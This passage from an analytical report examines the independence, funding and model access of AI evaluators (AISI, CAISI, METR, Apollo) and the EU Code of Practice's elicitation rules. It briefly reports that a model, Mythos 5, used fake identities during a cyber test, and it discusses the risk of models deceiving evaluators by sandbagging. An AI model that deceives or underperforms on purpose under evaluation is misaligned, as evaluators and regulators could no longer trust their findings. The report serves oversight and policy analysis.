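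Congress funds CAISI, whose conflict of interest comes from its role in promoting US interests. NIST says CAISI's work in the International Network should "reflect American values" and that it will keep advocating for US interests there. CAISI also measures how far Chinese models trail American ones, so it has a reason to welcome a large American lead. To guard against bias in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw any scores. AISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions to CAISI's about GLM-5.2, which makes a serious bias in CAISI's evaluation of that model unlikely.

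METR relies on donations. In late 2025, it said each of its three main programmes of work could use about $5 million in 2026, for a total of about $15 million, 50% more than Congress allocated to CAISI. METR also accepts free tokens from developers. Under the budget rule in its 2024 protocol, a thorough test on the longest tasks could cost about $5 million. A developer could therefore harm METR as much by withdrawing free tokens as a client could by withdrawing a fee.

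METR also advises companies on their safety policies, so it may test a model against thresholds that it helped a company write. Its staff know those thresholds well, but they may be slow to notice when one is badly chosen. METR staff have contributed to AEF-1, a proposed standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. The standard could help readers judge such relationships.

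Apollo, by contrast, charges for its work. A developer that pays for three weeks of work will get more elicitation than a donor-funded evaluator could offer in three days. But a developer dissatisfied with the result can hire someone else next time, and Apollo faces that pressure even though it refuses fees that depend on the outcome.

| Body | What its access rests on | Who can limit publication | Who pays | Main pressure on its independence |
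|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Voluntary agreements | Ministers and AISI, for security and commercial reasons | UK government | Needs developers' goodwill for the next model |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements and the 2026 framework | The US administration | US Congress | A duty to promote American interests |
| METR | Contracts and goodwill | The developer, where the contract allows it | Donors, with free tokens from developers | Free access, and advice to the same companies |
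| Apollo | Contracts and goodwill | The developer, for results in its system card | Clients and investors | Repeat business |

### What explains the differences in access

METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days, while AISI didn't get access to it before release. The case is a good test of four possible reasons some evaluators get more access than others: legal leverage, security clearance, usefulness to developers and national politics.

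Neither METR nor AISI has legal power over Anthropic, so their own leverage can't explain the difference in their access. But a request from the US National Cyber Director's office carried weight because the Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market three months earlier. Legal leverage explains how the US government could shut AISI out. It doesn't explain how METR came to spend weeks inside Anthropic.

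Security clearance probably matters more for classified test questions than for access to a model. Clearance should have favoured AISI, whose staff include people from the intelligence agencies and whose interim director in May, Adam Beaumont, had been the top AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. This may help to explain why AISI was the only non-American government body to receive Mythos Preview. But METR, a private nonprofit, also tested an early version of that model, and it got access to Mythos 5.1 when AISI did not.

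Developers also have practical reasons to work with some testers. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, says companies "actually strengthen their system with us" by fixing the weaknesses the team finds. This fits earlier tests, in which companies allowed more time and shared more details for work on safeguards than for measuring capabilities. This benefit can't explain why AISI lost access in September, because AISI was no less useful then than in August.

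One version of this explanation is that AISI had embarrassed Anthropic in July by finding that an earlier model, Mythos 5, used fake identities during a cyber test. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that Anthropic neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to that finding. A grievance between Anthropic and AISI is unlikely to have been the main cause, because the White House's request applied to OpenAI as well.

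National politics is the explanation that best fits the events of September and October. The request singled out a foreign government's testers, an American official justified it by citing the companies' nationality, and access resumed after a British minister lobbied for it. AISI's powers and abilities did not change during that time. It remains unclear whether the White House objected to all foreign testers or only to foreign governments. Apollo began in London as a private organisation, so knowing whether it had access to the same models would help settle the question.

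Politics explains much less about earlier tests. AISI and Apollo both had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and a rush to release the model is a simpler explanation for that than politics. In 2026 politics determined whether AISI got a model at all, but usefulness seems to best explain the kind of access a developer volunteers.

### Elicitation in the EU's rules

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets a standard for elicitation that covers developers' own tests as well as outsiders'. Companies that sign the code promise at least state-of-the-art elicitation when they evaluate a model for systemic risks, meaning dangers large enough to affect the public across the EU. They must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for example by sandbagging. The methods named in the code include fine-tuning,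 scaffolding and changes to the computing budget.

Signatories to the code must elicit a model's capabilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and must also use tools and scaffolds that match those people will normally use with the model. The code combines AISI's comparison with an attacker and the International Network's concern with the purpose of a test.

The "state of the art" standard rises over time. A limit of 2.5 million tokens might have satisfied it in early 2025 but would be hard to defend for long hacking tasks now that AISI has published results at 50 and 100 million. The code contains no minimum budget and no rule for when to stop, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether a particular test met the standard. The code also gives 20 business days only as an example of adequate time, so a company could argue that a shorter test was enough.

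The code also requires signatories to bring in independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. Developers still choose the evaluator, so the code expands the market for METR and Apollo without giving them the right to test any particular model.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined when it came out. The AI Act itself binds every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. It gives the European Commission's AI Office legal powers that AISI lacks. The Office can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access through an API or by other means, including to the source code. The Act set August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

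The AI Office's power is mainly for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, so it doesn't guarantee a test before every release. It might not have covered Mythos 5.1, since Anthropic offered that model only to American organisations. An office that obtained a model by legal order would still need people who could build scaffolds, prepare fine-tuning examples and read transcripts.
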